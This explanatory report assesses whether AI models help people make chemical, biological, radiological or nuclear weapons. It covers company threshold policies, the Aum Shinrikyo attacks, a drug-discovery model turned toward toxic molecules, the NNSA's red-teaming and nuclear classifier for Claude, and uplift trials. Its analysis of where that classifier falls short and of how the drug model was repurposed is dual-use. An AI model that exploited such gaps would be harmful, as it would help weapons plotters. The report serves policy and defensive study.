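Anthropic responds that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks, or may flag a model well before it is dangerous. It also says that AI is developing too fast for it to specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a good reason not to fix a test years ahead, but a company could still say before each release which results would change its assessment. Anthropic already has a scale on which 4 means help at the level of a world-leading expert, so it could state how many experts would have to give a model a 4 before it treated that model as CB-2.

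Some of the vagueness is deliberate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a review of company policies by a group that campaigns on AI risk, criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it had defined its thresholds at the time. Anthropic kept a more specific list of worrying CBRN capabilities but shared it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. Publishing the list could show attackers where a model is most useful, but keeping it private means the public has to trust the few organisations that have seen it.

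A more serious objection is that the company that wants to sell the model also decides how dangerous it is. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what safeguards a model needs, is made up of company leaders. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study of how developers report their chemical and biological tests. It found that no model report met all of the study's criteria, so outsiders have trouble checking a rating even after a company publishes it.

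About once a year, Anthropic hires a third party to check whether it has followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. It must get a full external review of a risk report if the public version leaves out important information and the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not trigger this requirement, but an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time.

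Companies can also change their thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Its current policy has no separate threshold for state programmes. Such changes may reflect better understanding, but they make it harder to hold a company to what it said earlier.

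Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The change matters less for chemical and biological weapons than for other risks. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 protections at these thresholds regardless of its competitors.

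Defenders of self-assessment can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both activated costly safeguards in 2025, even though they could have used the evidence to argue for waiting. The laws in California and the EU add some outside pressure, but neither gives an outside expert the final say on a rating before release. Anthropic says third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. In a June 2026 policy proposal, it supported federal rules on testing for catastrophic risks and licensing the evaluators.

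So far, the dispute is more about the method than the resulting ratings. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but expects a later model to overcome the weaknesses that held this one back. He doubts that Anthropic's tests will show this beforehand.

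## Chemical weapons: the Aum Shinrikyo attacks and a 2022 drug-discovery test

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds concern people with only basic scientific training, because the companies think expertise is a large part of what these people lack. The history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, gives some idea of how much expertise helps. Aum had trained scientists, a great deal of money and years to work. It made a nerve agent, but its attacks killed far fewer people than its leader wanted.

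### Aum's resources and attacks

Shoko Asahara founded Aum in 1984 and taught that only true believers would survive a coming apocalypse. By the 1990s he was trying to bring it about and overthrow the government, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. His closest aides included scientists and doctors from Japan's top universities. Donations, yoga classes and health food businesses paid for land and equipment, and the scientists produced the nerve agent sarin and other chemical and biological weapons.

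Few terrorist groups have been as large or as rich as Aum Shinrikyo. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), a paper in *Politics and the Life Sciences*, puts its membership at about 50,000, most of them in Russia, and its assets at more than $1 billion. The group had offices in Germany, Sri Lanka, the United States and Russia. Police later found that it had acquired more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients.

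In 1994, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring more than 140. On 20 March 1995, five members released it on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects. ABC News reports that more than 6,000 people were sickened, while Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, counts just under 3,800 injured. The figures probably differ because the sources define casualties differently.

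In an article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, the national security analyst Peter Bergen (2026) cites the subway attack as evidence that these weapons are hard to use. Thirteen deaths is few for a nerve agent in a crowded, enclosed space, and Aum had far more money and scientific knowledge than most groups. He calls what such groups can achieve "weapons of mass disruption", which spread panic without killing as many people as their makers intend. He adds that US officials might have worried less about a large al-Qaeda attack after September 2001 if they had known this history better.

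The case is less reassuring when the thousands of injured are counted along with the dead. It is also a single case, and a group with the same resources but better luck or judgement might have caused much more harm.

### Why Aum fell short

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) is the most detailed account of the sect's weapons programme. The study, led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, is based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. Its findings suggest that Aum's problems had as much to do with how the group worked as with what its members knew.

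Aum got further with chemical weapons than with biological ones. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist and was not good at growing bacteria. One member fell into a vat of what was supposed to be botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Aum's several attempts to spread its biological agents also failed.

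Asahara's top aides ran the weapons projects themselves and even drove the trucks. This kept the work secret, but the aides exaggerated their progress to win his favour, so he could not reliably tell what worked.

The need for secrecy also slowed the programme. Danzig's team found the police "remarkably lax", but even their occasional interest led Aum to shelve the work several times. A lawyer for the victims told ABC News that the subway attack could have been prevented, but a botched investigation had failed to connect the sect to its earlier crimes. By March 1995 Aum's leaders expected a raid and prepared the attack in a hurry. The police arrived at the sect's headquarters two days after the attack.

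A modern chatbot would probably have helped most with Endo's problem, because he was a scientist working outside his specialty. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise suggests that a model can partly make up for such a gap, but the teams in that exercise only had to write a plan, while Endo failed in the laboratory. A chatbot would have helped the chemists less, since they had already made a lethal agent without one. It could not have stopped Asahara's aides from being dishonest or the police from intervening.

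Danzig's condition is that the person following the recipe is "appropriately trained", which Aum met by recruiting university scientists. The risk from chatbots depends largely on whether they can replace that training. If they can, three or four people might attempt what previously took a sect with scientists among its members. Otherwise, chatbots mostly save time for people who were already capable.

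Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments place too much weight on tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They use the case to make a point about biology, but it fits chemistry better and shows that one determined person can complete difficult chemical work. It is weaker evidence about nerve agents, which can kill the person making them and need an effective means of delivery. Aum did badly at delivery despite being well staffed.

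### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

Aum used sarin, a nerve agent chemists had known about since the 1930s. A 2022 study raised a different worry, that AI could propose toxic chemicals nobody has used before.

The study began in 2020, when the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological arms control asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's scientists had worked on medicines for decades, but they wrote of such misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Filippa Lentzos, who works at King's, co-authored the study.

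Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues altered their company's drug-discovery software, which normally avoids molecules it predicts will be toxic, so that it favoured them instead. In under six hours, on a 2015 Mac, it proposed about 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons. Many were new, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be more toxic than a known nerve agent, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

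The result made Urbina and Ekins uncomfortable, and they stopped there. They did not use the computer to narrow down the list, and they did not make or test anything. They published a short commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence and briefed the White House's science office.

The test showed that someone who already has and understands a tool built to make drugs safer can turn it to the opposite purpose with very little computing time. The six hours cover only the computer's running time, not the years the company spent developing the software or the experience of the people who changed it. The study therefore did not measure how much such a tool would help a novice, and was not designed to.

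It is unknown how many of the 40,000 molecules would really be that toxic. The known weapons among them suggest that the predictions had some value, but such software tends to be less reliable the less a molecule resembles those it was trained on, and the new molecules caused the alarm. Even a correct prediction covers only toxicity, and someone would still have to make the substance and deliver it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who makes a similar argument about biological weapons, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what looked possible in theory did not work in practice.

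A list of new molecules would not have solved any of Aum's problems, because the sect already had a deadly enough agent but lacked the ability to use it well. New agents are more attractive to a government with its own laboratories, which might want something that other countries' detectors and control lists don't cover. The study mentions "an adversarial state" as one possible actor.

They also worried about the step from designing a chemical to making it. Many companies make chemicals to order, and the researchers described this business as poorly regulated, with "few if any checks" to stop a customer from ordering something new and extremely toxic. If that is right, a customer could have a company do the hardest laboratory work, at least for small amounts.

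The software was not a chatbot, so it had no conversation to monitor and no refusal training. The wording of a request was therefore irrelevant, and safety depends on who can run the software and change its goal. Urbina and colleagues suggested keeping such models on the developer's own servers, checking users' credentials and limiting how many molecules each user can generate. They also proposed a hotline for reporting suspicious work and better ethical training for science students. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology really helps to produce weapons.

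### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, was following the subject well before ChatGPT. In 2012, its Scientific Advisory Board noted the growth of chemical databases, and in 2018 it included a section on AI in a report. In October 2024, the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention, with 190 participants from 46 member states. A working group of 15 experts then spent 2025 studying the technology and published its final report in March 2026.

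The group cites the Urbina study as an example of how such models can reduce the expertise needed to search for dangerous chemicals. It lists chatbot-style language models among the tools open to misuse, but gives more space to specialised software that plans how to make a chemical and to laboratories that customers can operate remotely. Anyone can use some of this planning software without an identity check. The group also points out that a user who relies too heavily on a tool may make something dangerous by mistake.

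Their recommendations resemble the safeguards that chatbot developers already use. Suppliers of chemistry software could verify their users, screen for attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The OPCW would keep a list of these suppliers and tell them about the risks. It would also draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual query patterns or anonymous access for sensitive work. These measures would be voluntary for companies unless a government made them law.

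The distinction between chatbots and specialised tools is also becoming less clear. The working group describes AI agents that can coordinate several stages of design and evaluation over long periods with little guidance. An agent built on a general-purpose model could run chemistry software for a user who doesn't know how to run it. The model's refusals would then matter again, because the user would be asking for the work in ordinary language.

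More direct evidence about general-purpose models is mixed. The three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic disagreed about how useful it was, and the Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues did not confirm material uplift for chemical weapons. Neither result rules out help with particular steps.

### How controls on ingredients work

Controls on precursors, the ingredients for a chemical weapon, are meant to keep certain chemicals away from people with no lawful use for them and to help the authorities spot suspicious purchases early enough to act. These controls don't depend on what a would-be attacker knows.

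The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it lists into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much lawful industry needs them. The strictest schedule covers chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, and the loosest covers chemicals that factories make in large quantities. Companies that handle more than certain amounts of listed chemicals must declare them to their government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors can visit the sites to check the declarations.

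Many exporting countries also control trade in chemicals that can be used to make weapons. They coordinate their lists through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985 after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons through ordinary commerce. An exporter needs a licence to sell a listed chemical abroad, so officials can ask who the buyer is and what the chemical is for. Within a country, control depends largely on suppliers knowing their customers and reporting odd orders to the police.

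Aum faced few of these obstacles. Danzig's team found that Aum could easily buy the materials and equipment it needed on the open market, which was one reason its chemical work succeeded. The Convention was not yet in force, and Japan passed its law against making or possessing sarin only after the attacks. A group that tried to buy 100 tons of ingredients today would have to justify the purchase to far more people.

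*The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025) goes further and argues that scarce, closely policed precursors, rather than a lack of know-how, have kept amateurs from making nerve agents. If so, a chatbot that explains the chemistry changes little while the controls hold. We can't tell from the record whether this is right, because amateurs in recent decades have usually lacked both the materials and the training. Aum is one of the few cases where the materials were easy to get, and the members who succeeded were trained chemists. This suggests that know-how was also a barrier, and that the controls now matter more because chatbots may be lowering that barrier.

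An invented example shows how the two barriers interact. Suppose a plotter has a 20% chance of finding and understanding workable instructions, a 5% chance of then getting the ingredients unnoticed, and a 10% chance of making and delivering the weapon after that. The overall chance of success is the product of the three, or one in 1,000. If a chatbot made the first step certain, the overall chance would rise to five in 1,000, and further improvements to the instructions could not raise it any higher. If better controls then cut the chance of getting the ingredients from 5% to 1%, the overall chance would fall back to one in 1,000.

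The example treats the barriers as separate, but a chatbot may affect more than one of them. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes an alleged plot that police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up in November 2025. A doctor was trying to produce ricin, a plant toxin, and according to one assessment used search engines and at least one public chatbot to research ingredients and suppliers. He had not isolated the toxin when police intervened. It is unclear from the account how useful the chatbot's answers were, so the case is evidence that plotters use chatbots, but not that chatbots help them much.

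Alexe's broader concern is that chatbots make plots harder to detect early. Intelligence services have traditionally watched for signs such as unusual purchases, suspicious laboratory work and the movements of trained people. When a plotter asks a chatbot instead of an expert, the early research leaves fewer traces, particularly if the model runs on the plotter's own computer. Buying materials then becomes one of the first steps that an outsider could notice.

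These controls have gaps, some of them unavoidable. Many precursors have lawful uses, so a rule strict enough to stop every misuse would also stop much lawful manufacturing. Lists can also omit dangerous chemicals. The Convention's ban covers new chemicals intended as weapons, but the routine declarations apply only to listed ones. The OPCW's experts recommend using AI to look for dangerous chemicals and production routes that the lists miss. The organisation would have to guard the results carefully, since they would be just as useful to an attacker.

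Remote laboratories are a newer problem. A customer who sends instructions to an automated laboratory may never buy or handle the ingredients, so the OPCW's experts warn that monitoring purchases may give "only a partial picture". Laboratories would then have to take on some of the checks that suppliers and customs officers do now, by screening their customers and orders.

Precursor controls also can't stop people who obtain a finished weapon from an old stockpile, because they would need neither the ingredients nor a chatbot's help in making one. Finding and destroying those weapons is a separate task, and Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for that work.

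## Nuclear weapons: the Nth Country Experiment and a classifier built with the US government

The history of chemical weapons makes it hard to tell how much protection comes from controlled ingredients and how much from missing know-how. In the 1960s, a US government laboratory studied part of the know-how for nuclear weapons separately by asking a few young physicists to design a bomb from public sources. The study excluded the problem of obtaining the material.

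### Three physicists and a library

France tested its first bomb in 1960 and became the fourth country with nuclear weapons. American analysts then began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning any state that might come next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, reports that President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

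The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab in Livermore, California, began its Nth Country Experiment in the spring of 1964. The declassified *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) contains the operating rules. The experiment tested whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no classified information. A small number of these weapons had to be enough to significantly affect a small country's foreign relations.

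David Dobson and David Pipkorn started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had received doctorates in physics in 1964, but none had worked on weapons. Selden's thesis was on liquid helium. Before his job interview he tried to learn everything he could about nuclear physics, and he found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little he knew.

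The physicists worked in a laboratory full of weapons designers, who could have given something away with a facial expression, so technical questions and answers had to be in writing. Laboratory staff would run any calculation or experiment that the physicists specified, but would not volunteer advice. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, compare the staff to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't tell the tourist he is driving the wrong way.

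The laboratory had planned for the experiment to last one year. The physicists submitted their final report in December 1966, and the experiment ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test of the design. Because much of the work was part-time, it took only about three person-years.

The official verdict was that they had succeeded. A State Department notice called the result "a workable nuclear weapons design". According to Dobson, James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the experiment, told the physicists their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly as large as the one at Hiroshima.

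### An uplift test without the AI

The Nth Country Experiment resembles the comparison group in an uplift trial. It indicates that a small team of good physicists could produce a design from the open literature of the 1960s. A chatbot might save a similar team today months of work or replace one member, but the team could produce a design without it.

The result is much weaker evidence of what novices could do. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the use of the laboratory's computers and technical staff.

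A chatbot might ease some of the difficulties they had. Dobson and Selden recalled that a major part of the problem was "to come up with the right questions". Early on, the physicists put off some requests to the laboratory, and dropped others, because they didn't want to look foolish. A chatbot can suggest questions as well as answer them, and nobody has to be embarrassed in front of it. But the physicists got their calculations from experts at a weapons laboratory, whereas someone relying on a chatbot would have to notice its mistakes alone.

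The team designed a bomb but didn't build one. Under the rules, they assumed that "any material may be fabricated in any shape", which removed manufacturing and procurement from the exercise. Frank doubted that documents were enough. He wrote that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would consider it much harder to pass on knowledge and understanding.

The experiment also left out what Frank called the first major technical problem, producing the uranium or plutonium for the bomb. An appendix to the 1967 report estimated that the plants to produce it would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, at the prices of the time, and would employ several hundred people. The weapon factory would need about 400 more. Being given a perfect design would therefore have saved three person-years of work in a project that needed hundreds of people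 every year.

The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, though it agrees that design information deserves special protection. The US Department of Energy evidently also thinks design information needs protection. When it released the reports, it withheld the list of publications the physicists had used, even though all of those publications had been public.

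### Why Anthropic needed the government

The physicists needed security clearances to read their own notes, because American law treats most information about the design of nuclear explosives as secret, no matter who produces it or where it comes from. An AI company's staff therefore lack the correct answers they would need to check a chatbot's responses, and they could be creating secret information if they worked those answers out themselves.

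Anthropic therefore went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. In April 2024 the agency's experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to get dangerous information out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The agency's staff could compare the answers with what they knew without telling Anthropic which ones were right. A later phase, planned to last until February 2025, covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

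Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, doesn't disclose how much knowledge of nuclear weapons the tests found in the models. It reports that after a year of testing, the NNSA gave the company a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read, and they used it to build a classifier.

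The NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they had to test the classifier without showing each other their data. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts from examples the agency supplied (more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

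### What 96% accuracy means

In these preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Judging by the error rates, about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful. If there were exactly 300 prompts, around 219 were harmful and 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 of the harmful ones.

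The overall accuracy figure is of little use because almost every conversation in real use is harmless. In this test, a classifier that flagged everything would have been 73% accurate.

The perfect record on harmless prompts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only 81 prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 44% chance of getting all 81 right. If that classifier then screened 100,000 harmless conversations on nuclear subjects and ten harmful ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten real cases, so roughly one flag in 100 would be correct.

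The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to real conversations. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier seems to work best as a first pass, followed by a slower check to sort the results.

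We know less about how many harmful conversations the classifier missed in real use, since nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic's best example is that the classifier caught deliberately alarming prompts from some Anthropic testers who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but a person with a real plot would have reason to sound less alarming. Anthropic describes its artificial prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and it reports no separate result for reworded ones. Axios adds that Anthropic used artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If some prompts were used for both, the reported detection rate is probably too high.

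Anthropic also ran the classifier, which it called an experimental addition, on only an unstated percentage of Claude's traffic. If that had been half, the classifier could have caught at most about 47% of harmful conversations, even if it performed as well as it did in testing. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) said the classifier was meant to block worrying conversations, whereas Anthropic wrote of monitoring them.

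### Other developers, and the break with Washington

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Almost a year later, OpenAI's fast classifier for GPT-5.6 still did not cover nuclear weapons.

The partnership then ran into a dispute unrelated to the classifier. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that fire without human involvement. AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology on 27 February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

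Agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

In August a federal judge in California found the Pentagon's designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The appeals court's decision concerns the Defense Department's systems and contracts, not the Department of Energy's. It is unclear whether the joint nuclear work has continued.

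Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the NNSA's help. Checking new models without it is harder, because later versions of Claude may know or work out things that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not, and only people with security clearances can tell. The arrangement was voluntary, like CAISI's agreements with developers, so either side could leave for reasons unrelated to nuclear risk. A legal duty to test with cleared experts would be harder to abandon, but the EU, California and New York laws cannot require the NNSA to take part.

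### Does the classifier guard anything?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, thinks the exercise is "security theater". As summarised in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal any and the classifier is unnecessary.

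Khlaaf is right that a model can't leak a secret it was never given, but the Nth Country Experiment suggests that it could still reconstruct one. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had no secrets either, yet they combined public information into a document that the government still largely withholds almost 60 years later. A model trained on much of the public literature might do some of the same work for its user.

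The experiment also supports the sceptics, however. If capable physicists could design a bomb without secrets or AI, then a lack of design information isn't what has kept most countries and every terrorist group from having one. The stronger sceptical argument is therefore that a terrorist group without fissile material would be little closer to a bomb even if a chatbot answered every question correctly.

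The word "safeguards" has an older meaning in the nuclear field. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) explains that nuclear safeguards are meant to deter the spread of weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. Inspectors who check for missing plutonium will notice a diversion whether or not a chatbot gave advice. The report also criticises efforts to loosen nuclear regulation and to use generative AI to speed up the licensing of nuclear facilities. If guarded material is the main protection, weaker controls at those facilities are a greater concern than a chatbot's answers.

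The sceptics' argument is weakest for states, since a government can build the plants that produce the material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a paper in the journal Risk Analysis, argues that language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff needed to design a bomb and conceal the work. Concealment is the greater worry. The paper attributes the past success of controls to the difficulty of acquiring fissile material and the visibility of large nuclear sites. Expert help with hiding a programme would make those sites harder to detect, and a smaller staff would mean fewer people who might reveal the programme.

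The paper simulates what could happen if tools for building weapons improve quickly with AI while tools for detection improve in occasional steps. Outsiders could become less and less certain about who is close to a bomb, though investment in detection can still change the outcome. The results depend on the assumed rates of progress, and they can't show that AI is already helping anyone to hide a programme.

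Even if the argument about states is correct, it does little to justify a classifier on Claude. A government with a secret weapons programme would be unwise to discuss it with an American company's chatbot, and it could run an open-weight model on its own computers. It can also train physicists, and Livermore's results suggest it needs only a few to design a bomb. The better responses are intelligence work, inspections and diplomacy that makes governments want a bomb less.

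A terrorist group might instead try to steal or buy material, which is the route that the Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues modelled. A chatbot could conceivably help with the planning and secrecy needed throughout, but it couldn't create a seller. Selden, who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, considered a terrorist bomb possible, but only for a group that was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". Such a group would probably depend less on a chatbot than most.

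The argument that guarded material limits the risk is weakest for radiological weapons. They need no fissile material, and hospitals and industry use radioactive sources at many more sites than those where states keep plutonium. They were also the only weapons for which the Amazon trial confirmed material uplift. A radiological weapon would usually do far less harm than a nuclear explosion, and contamination and panic would probably affect more people than the radiation itself. But a chatbot's help is more likely to matter for a radiological weapon than for a nuclear bomb, because almost nobody can obtain fissile material. Anthropic's description of its classifier mentions only nuclear weapons, so it is unclear how well the classifier would recognise a conversation about radiological ones.

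## Controlled trials of whether AI helps novices

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure uplift. Researchers divide similar people into groups, give only some groups an AI model, and compare what the groups achieve. The trial in which Amazon found uplift for radiological weapons covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but its participants only wrote plans. Other researchers have tested novices on written biology problems or laboratory work, and AI appeared to help far more with the written problems.

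### Planning an attack with and without a model

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to take part and checked the coursework of the 2,000 or more who registered. They turned away anyone who had finished a degree in the relevant field. They report 527 participants, but the group sizes in their table add up to 531. They don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the findings.

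Participants in each domain fell into three groups. The crossover group spent six hours writing a plan with a search engine, then four hours on a second day revising it with the model. The control group wrote a plan with a search engine and did not revise it with the model. The treatment group had the model from the start.

This design separates two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the gain from writing a plan with the model instead of a search engine, so the researchers compared the treatment group's plans with everything the other two groups wrote on the first day. Revisionist uplift is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan, so they compared each crossover participant's plan before and after revision. Nobody spent four extra hours revising with only a search engine, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement after revision.

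Sixty-seven experts graded the plans. Scientists judged the technical content, and specialists in terrorism, intelligence or policing judged whether the plotter could carry out the plan without getting caught. At least four experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model, and staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" beforehand. The experts rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the chance of success at each stage as a percentage.

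Gupta and colleagues counted a difference as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, meaning that a gap that large would rarely arise by chance, and equal to at least 10% of the scale. The usual cutoff for significance is 5%, but testing 20 unrelated measures at that level would produce about one false positive on average. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of comparisons, so each of 20 measures would have to reach 0.25%. The 10% minimum meant a gain of one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on an estimate of success. A measure had to meet both conditions for generative and for revisionist uplift, so extra time alone could not produce a positive result.

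Only the radiological domain met the rule:

| Domain | Participants | Material uplift | Plans made with the model that experts rated expert-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | No | 69% |
| Biological | 139 | No | 19% |
| Radiological | 120 | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | 135 | No | 26% |

The radiological gain was clearest in the technical quality of plans written from scratch, and the paper describes it as slightly above the threshold. For chemical weapons, the model gave no technical uplift. It improved the operational side of existing plans, but too little to count as material uplift, and this is the comparison that extra time could inflate. The researchers found no material uplift for biological or nuclear weapons. In at least one domain, one of the two comparisons showed that the model significantly improved plans, while the other showed that it significantly worsened them.

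The model could have helped participants and still produced a negative result under this rule. A real gain of eight percentage points would be too small to count, and with about 45 people in each group, the trial might not have detected it anyway.

The share of expert-level plans does not measure uplift because it has no comparison group. Experts applied this rating only to plans made with the model, when they judged its instructions to be as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD. Of the chemical plans made with the model, 69% earned the rating. If the same share of those written with a search engine would have earned it, the model added nothing. Something like this may have happened, since by the trial's rule the chemical plans made with the model scored no better on technical measures than those written with a search engine. Almost the same share of radiological plans reached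 expert level, but the model did make a material difference to those.

Expert-level instructions also don't guarantee a workable plan. The technical experts estimated that the chemical plans made with the model had an average 11% chance of delivering the weapon.

Nobody carried out the plans, so these percentages are informed guesses, and they may be too high. The experts gave the radiological plans made with the model about a 23% chance of delivering the weapon, but only three of 42 known radiological plots (7%) got that far. Generous grading would raise both groups' scores, so it would not create uplift by itself, but it makes the absolute figures hard to trust.

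The nuclear result is no evidence about help with designing a bomb, because participants planned only how to acquire and move the material.

Amazon had a commercial interest in a low score because it was testing its own model before release. It still published an unfavorable result, and outside specialists from Nemesys Insights co-wrote the paper. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the weaknesses the trial had found and updated its content filter. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. The paper doesn't include scores for the retest, so outsiders can't tell how far the uplift fell.

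### Written trials in biology

Researchers have tested biology more often than the other domains. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early trial at the think tank RAND, in which 15 small teams had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. Eight experts scored the plans' feasibility on a nine-point scale.

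Among the 12 main teams, those with one model scored 0.12 points higher than those with only the internet, and those with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time, but they did not measure how far beyond. They also acknowledged that differences between the teams' members probably mattered more than access to a model.

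OpenAI ran a trial at about the same time with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The trial found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, according to a comparison of studies by Gupta and colleagues. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating either result as conclusive because both studies had serious limitations.

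Newer models helped more. In a 2025 planning trial by Anthropic, with eight to ten people in each group, the uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put stronger protections on Opus 4.

Their own trial used difficult biology problems instead of attack plans. Fifty-seven novices worked on eight sets of problems, either with several AI models or with only ordinary internet search, and spent up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one computer-based task under one condition.

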